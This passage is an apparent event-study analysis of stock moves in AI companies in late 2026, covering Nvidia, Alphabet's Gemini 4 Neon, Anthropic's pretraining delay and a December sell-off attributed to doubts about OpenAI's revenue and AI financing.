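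It is also unlikely that investors shared such forecasts in October and then abandoned them, because these yields would have fallen by several points. More likely, few investors had ever based prices on a date like 2027. Moreover, the AI Futures Project tried to predict what AI will be able to do, while Nvidia's shareholders had to predict how many chips customers would buy, at what price, and with whose money.

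### The release of Gemini 4 Neon

Nvidia's shares fell 2.9% on November 18, the day Google released Gemini 4 Neon, a model cheaper than its best rivals. The fall resembles the one after DeepSeek's release, but the table shows other events that week that could also explain it. The table's figures come mainly from 财联社's *美股收盘：英伟达再挫3%创16月新低，标普五连跌* (2026), Semblen's *AI and chip stocks fall before Nvidia earnings*, *US-Börsen lassen deutlich nach* (2026) and Bomey.

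| Day | Market | Nvidia | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, November 17 | Dow −1.6% | Fell | AI shares fall ahead of Nvidia's results. The results come out after the close, and Nvidia's new chairman rules out Huang's return. |
| Wednesday, November 18 | S&P 500 −0.2% | −2.9% | Investors react to the results. Federal Reserve minutes point to a rate rise, and one governor suggests a half-point rise. Oil falls, and so do pending home sales. Target and TJX report good results. Google releases Neon. Anthropic sets its share price. |
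| Thursday, November 19 | S&P 500 −2.0% | −3.3% | Anthropic's shares start trading. |
| Friday, November 20 | S&P 500 −3.7% | −14% | Reuters reports the SEC inquiry. Anthropic's shares fall 8.5%. |

The timing alone contradicts this story. The page for Kavukcuoglu's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) gives its publication time as 21:00 UTC, which is 4 p.m. in New York, when the stock market closes. Unless the news leaked, Wednesday's prices can't include any reaction to Neon. Most investors could first respond on Thursday, so a three-day window should run from Wednesday to Friday instead of from Tuesday to Thursday.

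That shift greatly changes the result. If Nvidia's shares typically move twice as much as the S&P 500, their abnormal returns were −2.4% on Wednesday, +0.7% on Thursday and −6.6% on Friday. Both windows include Wednesday and Thursday, which add up to −1.7%. Adding Friday makes the total −8.3%, but the report about Nvidia's accounting, which was unrelated to Google's model, came out that day.

Comparing companies doesn't help explain the price moves either. On Wednesday, AMD rose 5.3% and Broadcom 3.6%, although cheaper AI should have hurt them as well as Nvidia. Their gains are consistent with bad news that affected only Nvidia. Amazon rose 3.8%, while Alphabet, which had a new model to sell, rose only 0.6%. UnitedHealth unexpectedly fell 10%, which weighed on the Dow.

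Alphabet's large rise came on November 30, seven trading days after Neon's release. The shares gained 7.35% after the investment bank Jefferies described Neon as one of the top models, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026). But Constantin (2026), in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*, had already reported on November 19 that Neon ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index and cost $3 per million input tokens. Perhaps investors paid attention only after a bank highlighted the model, as some may have done with DeepSeek's technical report. An event study with a three-day window around the release would miss this rise, and a longer window that captured it would also include the SEC report, Huang's return and Anthropic's announcement on November 30.

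### Anthropic's training delay

On the morning of November 30, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model acts as people intend). Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when trading opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). They closed up 15.9% at $106.45, their highest close so far, adding about $190 billion to the company's value.

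So the shares rose sharply on the day, although a delay should lower them. If the delay pushed all of Anthropic's future profits back by six weeks and investors required a return of 12% a year, the company's value should fall by 1 − 1.12^(−6/52), or about 1.3%. A fall that small would not be noticeable in a share that had moved by 8.5% or more on at least two of its first six trading days. The loss could be greater if customers left for a rival with a newer model.

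Several other things could have produced the gain:

- **A recovery was already under way.** Anthropic had gained 11% on Friday, November 27, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). Working backwards from the closing prices, the shares stood at about $82.80 before that, just below the $83 offer price, and some investors may have been looking for a bargain.
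- **Other AI shares rose too.** Broadcom gained 3.8% and the Nasdaq 1.4%. This explains only part of Anthropic's rise, since subtracting even twice the Nasdaq's return leaves an abnormal return of 13%.
- **Investors heard that Anthropic's models could break encryption.** Rumours had spread over the weekend, and Reuters reported that Anthropic had found weaknesses in cryptography designed to resist quantum computers. Cloudflare rose 11.9% and Palo Alto Networks 10.1% that day (정, 2026, *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*). Anthropic and OpenAI later stated that their discoveries don't affect the new US post-quantum standards, but investors couldn't have known that on Monday.

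The rumours make the rise especially hard to explain because they could make the delay itself look like good news. A lab that postpones training to tighten security may seem to have something valuable to protect. Others attributed the rise to greater trust in the company. One day's price and less than two weeks of trading history are not enough to separate these explanations.

If many investors had thought that a six-week delay would lose Anthropic its place in the race, the shares probably wouldn't have reached a record close. Chip makers' shares rose as well, so investors don't seem to have expected fewer orders. They may have thought that six weeks didn't matter much. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project (2026) later reached a similar view in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, where they modelled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only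 two to three days.

### What investors doubted

December 4, after the main fall, is the best day for testing the competing explanations. The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal target. Customers had shown little enthusiasm for its latest model, GPT-6.2, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). The figures below come from Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as Tech Stocks Sink* and the Associated Press's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). The Associated Press prices for AMD and Broadcom are from an hour before the close.

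| Company | Role in AI | Change on December 4 |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Rents out AI chips | −12.2% |
| Nebius | Rents out AI chips | −11.5% |
| Oracle | Sells computing to OpenAI | −9.5% |
| Broadcom | Makes AI chips | −8.1% |
| AMD | Makes AI chips | −7.8% |
| Nvidia | Makes AI chips | −7.8% |
| SoftBank (in Tokyo) | Owns part of OpenAI | −7% |
| Anthropic | Competes with OpenAI | +4.1% |

**Doubt about AI's progress** doesn't explain these prices well. If investors had decided that AI was improving more slowly than they had thought, Anthropic should have fallen with the others. Instead it rose 4.1%, though that is a small gain for such a volatile share and so only weak evidence. On November 30, investors also reacted as if they still had faith in the technology. Alphabet rose after a bank praised its model, and security companies rose on a report that AI had become better at breaking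 codes.

**Doubt about who will profit** explains the gap between Anthropic and SoftBank. SoftBank's shares were up 15% that day before they fell to a loss, a swing of about 19%, and the Associated Press gives the OpenAI report as one reason. The technology analyst Luke Lango told Kiplinger that demand had probably shifted between labs, because Anthropic's revenue was still growing well. However, a customer who leaves OpenAI for Anthropic still needs chips. Investors who expected only this shift would have had no reason to sell shares in Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic, yet those shares fell 8%.

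**Doubt about financing** can explain those losses. OpenAI would struggle to pay for the computing it has ordered from Oracle if its revenue stopped growing and investors became reluctant to cover the shortfall. The shares that fell most were those of companies that rent out computing, not those of chipmakers. Many of these companies have borrowed heavily, and debt magnifies losses. If a company owns $100 billion of data centres and owes $80 billion, its shareholders' stake is worth $20 billion. If lower expected demand then reduces the value of the data centres by 3%, that stake shrinks to $17 billion, a fall of 15%. This explanation also fits the timing of the autumn fall better than most, because investors were already worried about credit in October.

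Financing depends partly on expectations about AI progress, because lenders would worry less if they expected AI to earn enormous sums soon. But a lender can believe that AI will transform the economy in five years and still refuse a loan to a company that might run out of money in two.

Political uncertainty probably contributed to the fall in November, but its effects are hard to predict. A moratorium on new data centres would reduce Nvidia's sales, yet it could help companies that already own data centres, because scarcer computing would let them charge more. CoreWeave had nevertheless lost nearly a third of its value for the year by November 18. Stricter export controls would mainly hurt Nvidia and AMD, and don't explain why Oracle fell to its lowest price in more than three years in December.

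Doubt about Nvidia itself certainly played a part. Its shares fell far more than the market in the autumn, and on November 18 they fell while AMD's and Broadcom's rose. On December 4 Nvidia had more bad news of its own, a report that it would probably file its quarterly accounts late, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). But AMD and Broadcom, which had no late accounts, fell by about as much as Nvidia that day.

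Nvidia's size also made the S&P 500 fall more than the rest of the market. If the company made up 8% of the index on October 6, its 47.5% loss took 3.8 percentage points off the index by November 20, a third of the total fall. The other companies together still lost about 8.5%. By December the losses were concentrated in fewer companies. On December 4 the S&P 500 fell 1.5%, although more of its shares rose than fell.
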